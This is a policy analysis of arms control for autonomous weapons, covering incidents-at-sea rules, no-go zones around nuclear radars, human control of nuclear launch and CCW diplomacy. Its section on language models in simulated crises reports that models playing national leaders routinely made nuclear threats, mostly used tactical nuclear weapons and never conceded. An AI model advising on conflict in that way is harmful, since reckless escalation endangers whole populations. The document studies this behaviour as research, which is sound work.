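In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such encounters led the two governments to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Ships operating near each other had to stay well clear and use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing vessels. The two sides also agreed to give notice of exercises that endangered shipping, report accidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review what had happened.

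Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The old agreement does not clearly cover such systems, because its definition of a warship mentions a commissioned commander and a crew under naval discipline, and an uncrewed boat has neither on board.

A new agreement could govern encounters with the patrol boat at the disputed reef in ways that a targeting rule does not. The two navies could settle how close a crewed vessel may come, what warning the boat must give, and that it may not fire unless someone fires at it first. The coastguard captain would then know what the boat will do when his cutter approaches, and the boat's engineers would know which approaches to test. If the boat fired anyway, the navies would already have a channel for exchanging records.

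An incidents agreement depends on people recognising what kind of system they have encountered, and markings are meant to help them do so. A boat could carry a painted symbol or broadcast a radio signal to show that it has no crew, and perhaps that it can fire without an operator. A captain who saw the mark might decide not to bluff. Markings would be less useful in a war, because an enemy could use the signal to find the boat. They could also mislead, because an operator can switch a boat from remote control to autonomous fire in a moment without changing the painted symbol.

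Notification would work at a distance. Before sending autonomous weapons into an area, a state would announce the location and hours so that others could keep away or ask questions. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines is a precedent. It requires states to announce danger zones to shipping as soon as military needs permit, and it requires a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The CCW's amended protocol on mines also has rules on marking and recording minefields. CCW members therefore have experience with such measures, although they adopted them to protect civilians.

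An enemy can also learn from an announcement where to look, so few armies would give one before a surprise attack. Notification is probably most useful during exercises and patrols, when a government wants its rival to know that it is not preparing for war.

### Keeping weapons away from nuclear forces

The targeting rules alone would not protect an early-warning radar, even if losing it might start a nuclear war. Two governments could agree on no-go areas around such sites, keeping autonomous weapons at least 50 kilometres from each other's radars and missile submarine bases. Each would enter the coordinates in its weapons' software, and a drone approaching the boundary would have to turn back or disable itself.

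India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's reactors and other civilian and research nuclear facilities. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists every January with the latitude and longitude of each site. The agreement applies to every kind of attack and has survived several military crises. A similar agreement for warning radars should be feasible. The radars are enormous, do not move and appear on commercial satellite images, so a government would reveal little by listing them.

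Mobile launchers are much harder to protect. An army hides them from the enemy and will not share their coordinates. Ukraine could hardly accept a rule that protected every launcher capable of firing a nuclear missile, since Russia's Iskanders would then be immune from attack. A rule that protected only launchers with nuclear warheads would be easier to justify, but the owner might not want to reveal which launchers had them.

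A state could also abuse its no-go areas by moving ordinary air defences or aircraft into them, so the agreement would need to keep the areas small and limit what else they could contain. These difficulties limit the measure to radars and perhaps a few fixed bases, but attacks on some of these sites would be among the most alarming to a nuclear power.

### Who may decide to launch

*AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. The General Assembly addressed this use separately from autonomous weapons in resolution 80/23 of December 2025. Mexico led the drafting.

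In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the whole nuclear command system, including any part that uses AI. This goes further than a promise that a person will launch the weapons. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they would carry them out. It also mentioned biased or invented outputs and shorter decision times, concerns that would apply to a program that advises a president as well as one that could launch missiles by itself. No targeting rule covers either program in this way, because these concerns are about who decides and on what information, regardless of what the missile would hit.

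The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

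At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have supported some version of a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but none of them voted for the Assembly's resolution. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a long-standing policy of human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" their leaders' decisions, which the Assembly noted in the resolution they opposed. Pakistan had urged all nuclear powers to endorse human control, and on 19 October 2026 India told the disarmament committee that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

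Some may object mainly to the UN's role. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it saw attempts to determine the future of AI at the UN as "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The same objection would apply to the nuclear text, although the United States did not raise it there.

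Others criticised the drafting. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript, Japan said it abstained because the text had to balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically or set out concrete next steps. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back".

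The Swiss complaint matters most to anyone who wants a working rule. A president with ten minutes and a screen that shows incoming missiles is formally in control, so a useful commitment would have to be more specific. It could require, for example, that a warning come from two independent kinds of sensor and that officers be able to see the data behind any recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports no agreed definitions of this kind and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly did put the subject on its agenda for 2026, which obliges diplomats to return to it.

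Another proposal would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, so that people stayed close to any warhead being moved. This ban is easier to state than a rule about software, but Russia would have to give up Poseidon, a weapon it has spent years developing.

### Whether a rival could check

The most serious objection to all these measures is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone can be under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next. An inspector who read the code would have to trust the owner not to replace it afterwards. A digital fingerprint of the software could show whether it had changed, but only on the drones the inspector was allowed to examine. Armies also have a good reason to keep the code secret, since an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises targets could learn to fool it.

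Pakistan argued in its 2023 paper that national measures such as weapons reviews are insufficient because other states cannot verify them. It wanted a binding protocol with compliance and verification provisions, which voluntary confidence-building measures could add to but not replace. But it did not explain how anyone would verify that a weapon was under human control.

The best reply is to write rules about conduct that others can observe. The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors on board, because each navy could see where the other's ships went and where their guns pointed. An incidents agreement for uncrewed boats could work the same way, since a cutter's crew can tell that a boat has come too close without knowing who or what is steering it. For the same reason, a no-go area around a radar should exclude all armed drones. If it excluded only autonomous ones, a government could claim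 that an operator was in control.

This approach does not work for nuclear launch, because a state's command system is among its most closely guarded secrets. Leaders still have some incentive to keep a promise not to automate launch, even if nobody can check. A state that automated the decision in secret would gain little deterrence, because its enemies would not know, and it would bear the risk of an accident itself. This incentive is weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter.

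### What rivals would give up

A government may also prefer its rival not to know the rules. If the coastguard captain is unsure whether the patrol boat will fire, he may stay away from the reef. If he knows it will fire only when fired upon, he can harass it safely. Clear rules could therefore make a shooting less likely but lead to more harassment.

That trade is often worth making when both sides have nuclear weapons, because ten scraped hulls are less dangerous than one sinking. But the state whose boat is guarding the reef bears most of the burden, so it will want something in return, such as a limit on how close the cutter may come. Weaker states have a similar concern about treaties in general. The Pakistani analyst Moiz Khan argues that Pakistan should join an instrument on autonomous weapons only if its adversary does too, since joining alone would constrain Pakistan and leave its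 rival free. An agreement between two rivals meets this condition because it takes effect only once both have joined.

### The gap between forums

If different forums handle these measures, some risks may not be covered by any of them. In June 2026, governments and campaigners held the UN's first dedicated exchange on military AI and international security, over three days in Geneva. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States was among the countries that stayed away. Many participants warned that faster decisions make unintended escalation more likely. Klare adds that most of the discussion was about conventional operations, though some speakers raised nuclear command.

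Talks on autonomous weapons and talks on nuclear command could both easily leave out a conventional drone that approaches a nuclear early-warning radar, even though it concerns both. CCW delegates can call it a nuclear matter, while diplomats working on nuclear command can say that the drone is not part of any country's launch system. Two nuclear powers could agree on rules for such drones, but their agreement would not have bound Ukraine, whose drones struck the radar at Armavir.

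There are some new places to discuss the overlap. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) describes a forum that the UN's disarmament research institute planned to launch in October, as part of a centre with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The institute's head was vague about what the forum would do, and its guidelines for companies will be voluntary. The article also mentions a proposed alert system between the United States and China for AI problems that threaten national security. The two governments could use it to send an urgent explanation after a machine opened fire, if they agreed to use it for weapons.

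The nuclear launch decision has to stay outside the CCW, and the two navies concerned can most easily write the rules for encounters at sea. But a ban on sending conventional autonomous weapons against early-warning radars would fit within the convention and would bind every state that joined, including those without nuclear weapons.

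## The evidence that autonomy makes escalation more or less likely

Rules on escalation are worth negotiating mainly if autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. There are good theoretical reasons to think they do, chiefly that machines can act faster than people can correct them. But the direct evidence is little more than one wargame, a few accidents with air-defence systems and battlefield reports that are hard to interpret. There are better experiments on remotely piloted drones, which seem to calm some crises, and on language models playing national leaders, which often used nuclear weapons in simulations. But the CCW elements cover neither remotely piloted drones nor software that only gives advice. For weapons that select their own targets, the evidence justifies limits on automatic fire that sacrifice little, but nobody can use it to estimate how many crises those limits would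 prevent.

### How speed could turn a crisis into a war

Two automated artillery batteries can widen a war that has already begun. Altmann and Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that two swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other in a severe crisis could also start a war. Each side's software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waited might be destroyed. If it mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and counter-attacked, the two states could be at war before either government had decided to fight.

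Altmann and Sauer draw a comparison with civilian software. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program always set its price a fraction of a percent below the other seller's, while the other always charged about 27% more than the first. Each rule could make sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by almost 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds.

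Two automated forces could escalate a conflict if each answers an attack with slightly more force than it received, but the exchange dies out if each answers with less. The risk of escalation strengthens the case for the limit on engagements that the experts dropped.

In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and stopped the slide. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some analysts fear a military equivalent, a "flash war". Altmann and Sauer point out that a stock exchange has an authority that can impose a pause, but rival states do not. During the Cold War, people provided that pause. Warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds and a training tape for nuclear attacks, but officers usually had at least ten minutes to check.

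Mistakes are more dangerous when the victim cannot tell whether anyone ordered the attack. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes accidents from deliberate acts that provoke a rival more than intended, and autonomous weapons could cause both.

Pakistan feared that governments would be more willing to start a war if they risked few soldiers. Swarms add to the incentive to attack because they are cheap and can overwhelm defences with numbers, which gives an advantage to the side that strikes first. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these advantages is radically new by itself, and that their theory of runaway exchanges does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

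Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a route to nuclear war that does not require a strike on any nuclear site. A government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may fear that it will have no time to decide carefully whether to use its nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or authorise lower-ranking commanders to launch without further orders. Better targeting would not remove that fear. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz regards the effect of conventional autonomy on crises as a potentially "large risk".

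Altmann and Sauer considered a voluntary code of conduct based on IHL and national weapons reviews, which is close to what the GGE adopted nine years later. They concluded that it would do nothing for strategic stability, and called for a ban on deploying and using the weapons. That conclusion is too sweeping, because limits on where and how long the weapons operate would at least reduce chance encounters, though the code would not make two swarms that already face each other any more stable.

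### Reasons the theory may be wrong

These arguments rest on deduction and analogy. Horowitz writes that researchers lack the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, and he sets out the opposing case at similar length. Armies want weapons that work, and leaders dislike losing control over whether a conflict escalates, so both have reasons not to let software start a war. Tired or angry people also make mistakes. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

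Automated defences can also buy time by stopping an attack before it causes deaths that a government feels bound to avenge. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners, whose defences relied heavily on automation, intercepted nearly all of them, and President Biden reportedly urged Israel's prime minister to "take the win". Israel responded with a limited strike near Isfahan. Israel would have found restraint much harder if dozens of missiles had hit Tel Aviv.

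People supervised those defences, so the episode is better evidence for automation than for full autonomy. But it supports Singapore's objection in the GGE to requiring human intervention in air defence. A rule that slowed interceptors could increase strategic risk.

The danger may also change as armies gain experience. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little once it has improved, before their expectations match what it can do. If he is right, autonomous weapons will be most dangerous soon after armies adopt them.

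A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies are typically "an enabler, not a prime cause" of deterrence failure. On this view, autonomous weapons are unlikely to start a war between states with no dispute. The study also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies work together. A crisis over an island might involve hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks as well as autonomous boats, and a CCW instrument would cover only the boats.

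### What officers do when they lose a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains this kind of difference.

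Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board. The scenario was otherwise identical, and he assigned the participants at random.

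None of the four teams that had lost a drone proposed a military strike, whereas all three teams that had lost people did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," members of one team agreed. Two of the teams that had lost people also decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

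Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have chosen a strike whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three only one time in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

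The participants were Americans with military backgrounds, and no opposing team reacted to their decisions. An elected leader facing an angry public, or an officer from a country with only a few drones, might choose differently.

The aircraft in these experiments were remotely piloted, so they were not LAWS. The result should still hold when an enemy shoots down an autonomous aircraft, which has no crew either. But it does not hold when the autonomous weapon does the shooting. If an autonomous patrol boat kills four sailors, their government is in the same position as the teams that wanted to strike back. The result is also not an argument for autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone puts no crew at risk and a person still decides whether it fires.

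Drones may also cause more confrontations. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to widen. A Boston University account of his talk on this work, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, attributes the greater frequency to moral hazard, since leaders use force more readily when they are not endangering their own personnel. The net effect could go either way. If drones doubled the number of confrontations, each one would have to be less than half as likely to escalate for the number of wider wars to fall.

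### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could affect escalation by advising leaders rather than firing weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

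Both players made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95% of the games. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is consistent with the fear that leaders will choose badly if a war leaves them no time to think. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in those scenarios.

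Payne also programmed random accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one and only that player knew. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of the other cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. A mistake is most dangerous when a state has already escalated close to all-out war, which is a reason to prevent accidents early in a crisis.

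These simulations are better evidence of how the models behave than of how presidents would. No lives were at stake, every game had a winner, and the models' developers have since released newer ones. Earlier studies used even older models. According to Payne, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

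*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or simply to state a team's decision, so a president should not rely on their advice.

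### Machines that fire on the wrong target

The experiment closest to the CCW's subject is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the wargame, the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

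This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that the theory is plausible but not how often such escalation would happen. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's experiment, it also had no matching game with only crewed forces to show whether people would have escalated anyway.

Players in RAND's game signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that sets its weapons to act autonomously suggests that it may be unable to hold back, which can make its threats more believable. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility in this way. Limits on autonomy would remove this bargaining tool, which gives governments that value it a strategic reason to resist such limits.

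Real accidents provide firmer evidence of misidentification. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The human operators did not prevent the error because they trusted the system's classification. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

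The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights. If software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The proportion of false targets is higher in peacetime, when almost everything that approaches a patrol boat is harmless. Most of the boat's peacetime shots might therefore be mistakes, even at an error rate that an army could tolerate in war.

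People can also be less accurate than machines. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A requirement for human judgement would not have prevented that error, because the crew were already deciding whether to fire.

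None of these accidents widened a war. Britain and the United States were allies in 2003, and Iran, exhausted by eight years of fighting Iraq, accepted a ceasefire within weeks of losing the airliner. These accidents show how a weapon can hit the wrong target, but they aren't evidence that a rival would respond by escalating.

### What current wars show

Battlefield reports rarely establish whether a person or a machine chose the target. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document any attack in which a drone had selected its own target.

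In Ukraine, some drones use software to finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link. If the pilot has already picked the target, the drone falls outside the GGE's characterization of LAWS. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. That would make it a LAWS, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy and needs independent confirmation.

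On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries, damaging or destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that operators flew the drones and that software took over when the signal failed. Russia retaliated with heavy conventional strikes but did not use nuclear weapons, so an attack on nuclear forces does not always lead to nuclear use. But Russia could tell that Ukraine's leaders had ordered this attack. It would have been less certain of that if an autonomous weapon had found the bombers by itself.

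India and Pakistan fought with drones and missiles in May 2025. India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars and disabled a system at Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down Harop drones, which Israel developed from the anti-radar Harpy. Two days later they struck each other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed a ceasefire.

The drones may have let both governments retaliate without risking pilots, but they may equally have helped the fighting spread from the border to the air bases. Public accounts do not establish what effect the drones had, or whether any Harop selected its target without an operator.

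A wargame could test the role of autonomy more directly. Researchers could give every team the same crisis, in which a rival's patrol boat has killed four sailors. Some teams would learn that an officer had ordered the shot, and others that the software had fired by itself. A third group would also receive the boat's records and a prompt explanation from the rival. If that group were less inclined to retaliate, that would be evidence for restoring the traceability requirement. The UN's disarmament research institute could run the wargame with the people who will write the instrument.

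## Whether a consensus forum can agree more by 2028

The CCW's members can adopt an instrument only if none of them opposes it. By the end of 2028, they are more likely to extend the talks again or settle on a voluntary document than to adopt a binding protocol. A group of willing states could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, but most of the nuclear powers would probably stay out of it. The major powers have accepted new CCW rules when they had to give up little, so a rule requiring advance notice of autonomous patrols has a better chance of adoption than a limit on how the weapons operate in combat.

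### How objections empty a text

Under the consensus rule, one delegation can block a provision no matter how many others support it. If one delegation finds a sentence too strong and another thinks a weaker version would do harm, the only solution neither will oppose is to delete the sentence. This is why In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons.

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the CCW (North Korea does not). If each independently had an 80% chance of accepting a given provision, all eight would accept it about one time in six, so on average fewer than two of ten such provisions would survive. Governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a text can shrink even when every delegation is fairly accommodating.

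Supporters of a stronger text can also refuse consensus, and some hinted in September that they might. In the United Nations transcript of the last Thursday, Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". The experts then cut the ban on unpredictable weapons, among other things, and all three governments let the report pass. Blocking it would have left them with nothing to show for three years of work, while Russia, which was content with existing law, had much less to lose.

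Staffing mattered too. ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), summarizing reporting by *The Washington Post*, says that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed session, making their teams nearly twice the size of other delegations. The two countries made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. Small delegations have the same veto as large ones, but they can hardly use it on an amendment they have not had time to understand.

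One of the deleted provisions required a person to review targets identified by an AI system before a strike. Several resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June, but the government had not published a new version by late September. The United States may therefore have objected less to the practices than to an international commitment, since a president can rewrite a directive alone but not a protocol. If the new directive keeps those requirements, other delegations will have a good argument for restoring the deleted provisions in 2027.

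The November mandate shrank in the same way. Løvold, who supports a treaty, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that would be. This later became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed. The text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected, and those words were gone by half past three.

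Løvold also heard in corridor talk that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, no wording could have produced a negotiating mandate that night.

### Whether rivals would accept rules about their rivalry

The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank that ifeng cites, attributes the cooperation between the United States and Russia partly to the fact that both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. It adds that the Trump administration is sceptical of international oversight of AI, while Russia distrusts rules it sees as led by the West. A provision on escalation would need the consent of these two governments, whose rivalry creates much of the risk.

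There is some reason for hope, because rivals have a motive to accept mutual limits. An accidental war would hurt both sides in a way that a breach of humanitarian law in a distant conflict would not. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such limits when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But they did not need 126 other governments to do so, and a bilateral agreement spares both navies from explaining their patrols to other countries.

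Other states could also object. RBC-Ukraine lists Ukraine among the governments that supported a new protocol or were ready to, but while under Russian attack, Ukraine would have strong reason to oppose a no-go area around Russian early-warning radars. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be wary of a clause under which states would identify nuclear sites. A treaty with a strategic provision could therefore lose some supporters without winning over its opponents.

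Measures that don't mention nuclear forces have the best chance of reaching consensus. States could announce exercises with uncrewed boats or name an office for a rival to call after an accident. Neither measure would reveal how a weapon selects its targets.

### What the convention has managed before

In October 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company had offered a portable model for sale that year, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that autumn. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. It allows lasers that measure distance or disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind a person.

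All eight nuclear-armed members of the CCW have joined its protocol on blinding lasers, although the United States did so only in 2009. The ban therefore applies between all nuclear rivals in the convention, including the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan. But blinding lasers were never likely to start or decide a war between them.

China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons fits this pattern. It should be fairly easy to agree on but would change little, because no army is likely to want a weapon with all five of the features China listed. Limits on autonomous drones that keep working under jamming should be harder to agree on, because armies already want them.

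The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is a more encouraging precedent. It requires states to clear unexploded shells and bombs from territory they control after the fighting ends, and to record and share information about what they fired, as far as practicable. In December 2002 the parties asked experts to negotiate "an instrument", without calling it a protocol, and within a year they had a binding protocol. The United States, Russia, China, France, India and Pakistan have all joined.

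The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is sometimes forgotten. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, says that the CCW has adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years. The parties could agree on the protocol because cleaning up after a war barely limits how an army fights one. Even so, they made only part of the text binding. Measures to make ammunition more reliable, which would have affected what armies buy, are voluntary. An instrument on LAWS could likewise combine binding rules on lawful attack with a voluntary annex on notification and contact after accidents.

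The CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2011 for a different reason. These weapons scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode, and a group of states had already banned them by a separate treaty in 2008. The United States, supported by other large producers outside that treaty, then promoted a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. About 50 states blocked it because they thought it would give new legitimacy to weapons that most of them had banned.

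Here the supporters of strict rules were the ones who used the consensus rule. They protected the stronger treaty, but the powers that had stayed out of it accepted no new limit. Something similar could happen with autonomous weapons if willing states conclude their own treaty first and then find the CCW's version too weak to accept.

### Treaties without the major rivals

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has about 160 members and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has more than 110. Of the eight nuclear powers in the CCW, only Britain and France, which are allies, have joined either treaty. The treaties therefore bind both members of only one of the 28 possible pairs among those eight powers.

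Both treaties have spared many civilians, and for years the stigma also discouraged some governments that had not joined from using the weapons. Anews's 2021 description of mines and cluster munitions as "practically outlawed worldwide" was too strong even then, and the war in Ukraine has made it less accurate. Russia has used cluster munitions there since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster treaty in March 2025. Over the following winter, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty that covers only one side of a rivalry is liable to lose members as war becomes more likely, which is when limits on escalation would matter most.

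Wide membership does not guarantee restraint either. India and Pakistan had both joined the CCW's amended protocol on mines before their crisis of 2001–02, but they still mined long stretches of their border during it. The protocol allowed this dangerous deployment as long as they marked the minefields and kept civilians out.

Diplomats told Anews in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the countries that joined produced none. That objection has since weakened. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) notes that the 46 countries then ready to negotiate included some with a declared military interest in the weapons. A treaty among willing states could therefore affect arsenals, but probably not on both sides of a nuclear rivalry.

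Even a voluntary text can lose strategic content as more governments join. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the military use of AI, with a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It dropped the nuclear commitment when it relaunched the declaration that November with support from dozens of states, and Russia and China still did not endorse it.

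### What the General Assembly votes add

The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have had overwhelming support. The resolutions go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The totals below for the committee's 2023 vote come from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), and the list of opponents comes from Computer Weekly. Stop Killer Robots gives the later totals in favour in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

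| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States among them |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become stronger, while the number of governments supporting them has hardly changed. In 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument, and about as many governments supported it as had supported the first, much milder resolution.

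Small changes in vote totals mean little. In 2025, 164 states voted for the text in the full UN General Assembly, eight more than in committee a few weeks earlier. Some of that difference probably reflects which delegates were present.

Which governments changed sides matters more than the vote total. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025 and 2026. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the opponents in 2026. Four of the five governments that opposed the 2026 resolution have nuclear weapons, as does China, which abstained. A vote in favour does not commit a government to join a treaty, so the 163 votes in favour are an upper estimate of support for negotiations and a poor guide to future membership.

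### The routes to 2028

Most public predictions about the talks have been verbal. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots said in 2021 that hope of progress within the CCW had vanished. That prediction was right about a treaty but too pessimistic about a text, since the experts adopted the elements five years later. In November 2026, Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while Løvold expected more delaying tactics.

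The percentages below are rough judgements based on the history of the talks. The first three add up to 100%, and a treaty negotiated elsewhere could accompany any of them.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance | Major military powers | Strategic risks it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding CCW protocol | About 5% | All would have agreed to the text, but each could decline to join | Some wartime malfunctions |
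| Voluntary document adopted in the CCW | About 30% | Probably all | Some accidental clashes, if it includes notification and contact |
| Another extension, or no agreement | About 65% | All could stay in the talks | None directly |
| Treaty through the General Assembly or a willing group | Under 5% for a finished treaty, about 25% for a start to negotiations | Perhaps France and Germany, but probably not the United States, Russia or Israel | Loss of control among members, and escalation only in part |

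A binding protocol would require both the United States and Russia to change their positions. The experts will recommend its legal form in 2028, and the parties' annual meeting usually takes place in November. The American presidential election is on 7 November that year, so an outgoing administration may well instruct the American delegation. American policy on these weapons has changed before, but a new president would not take office until January 2029.

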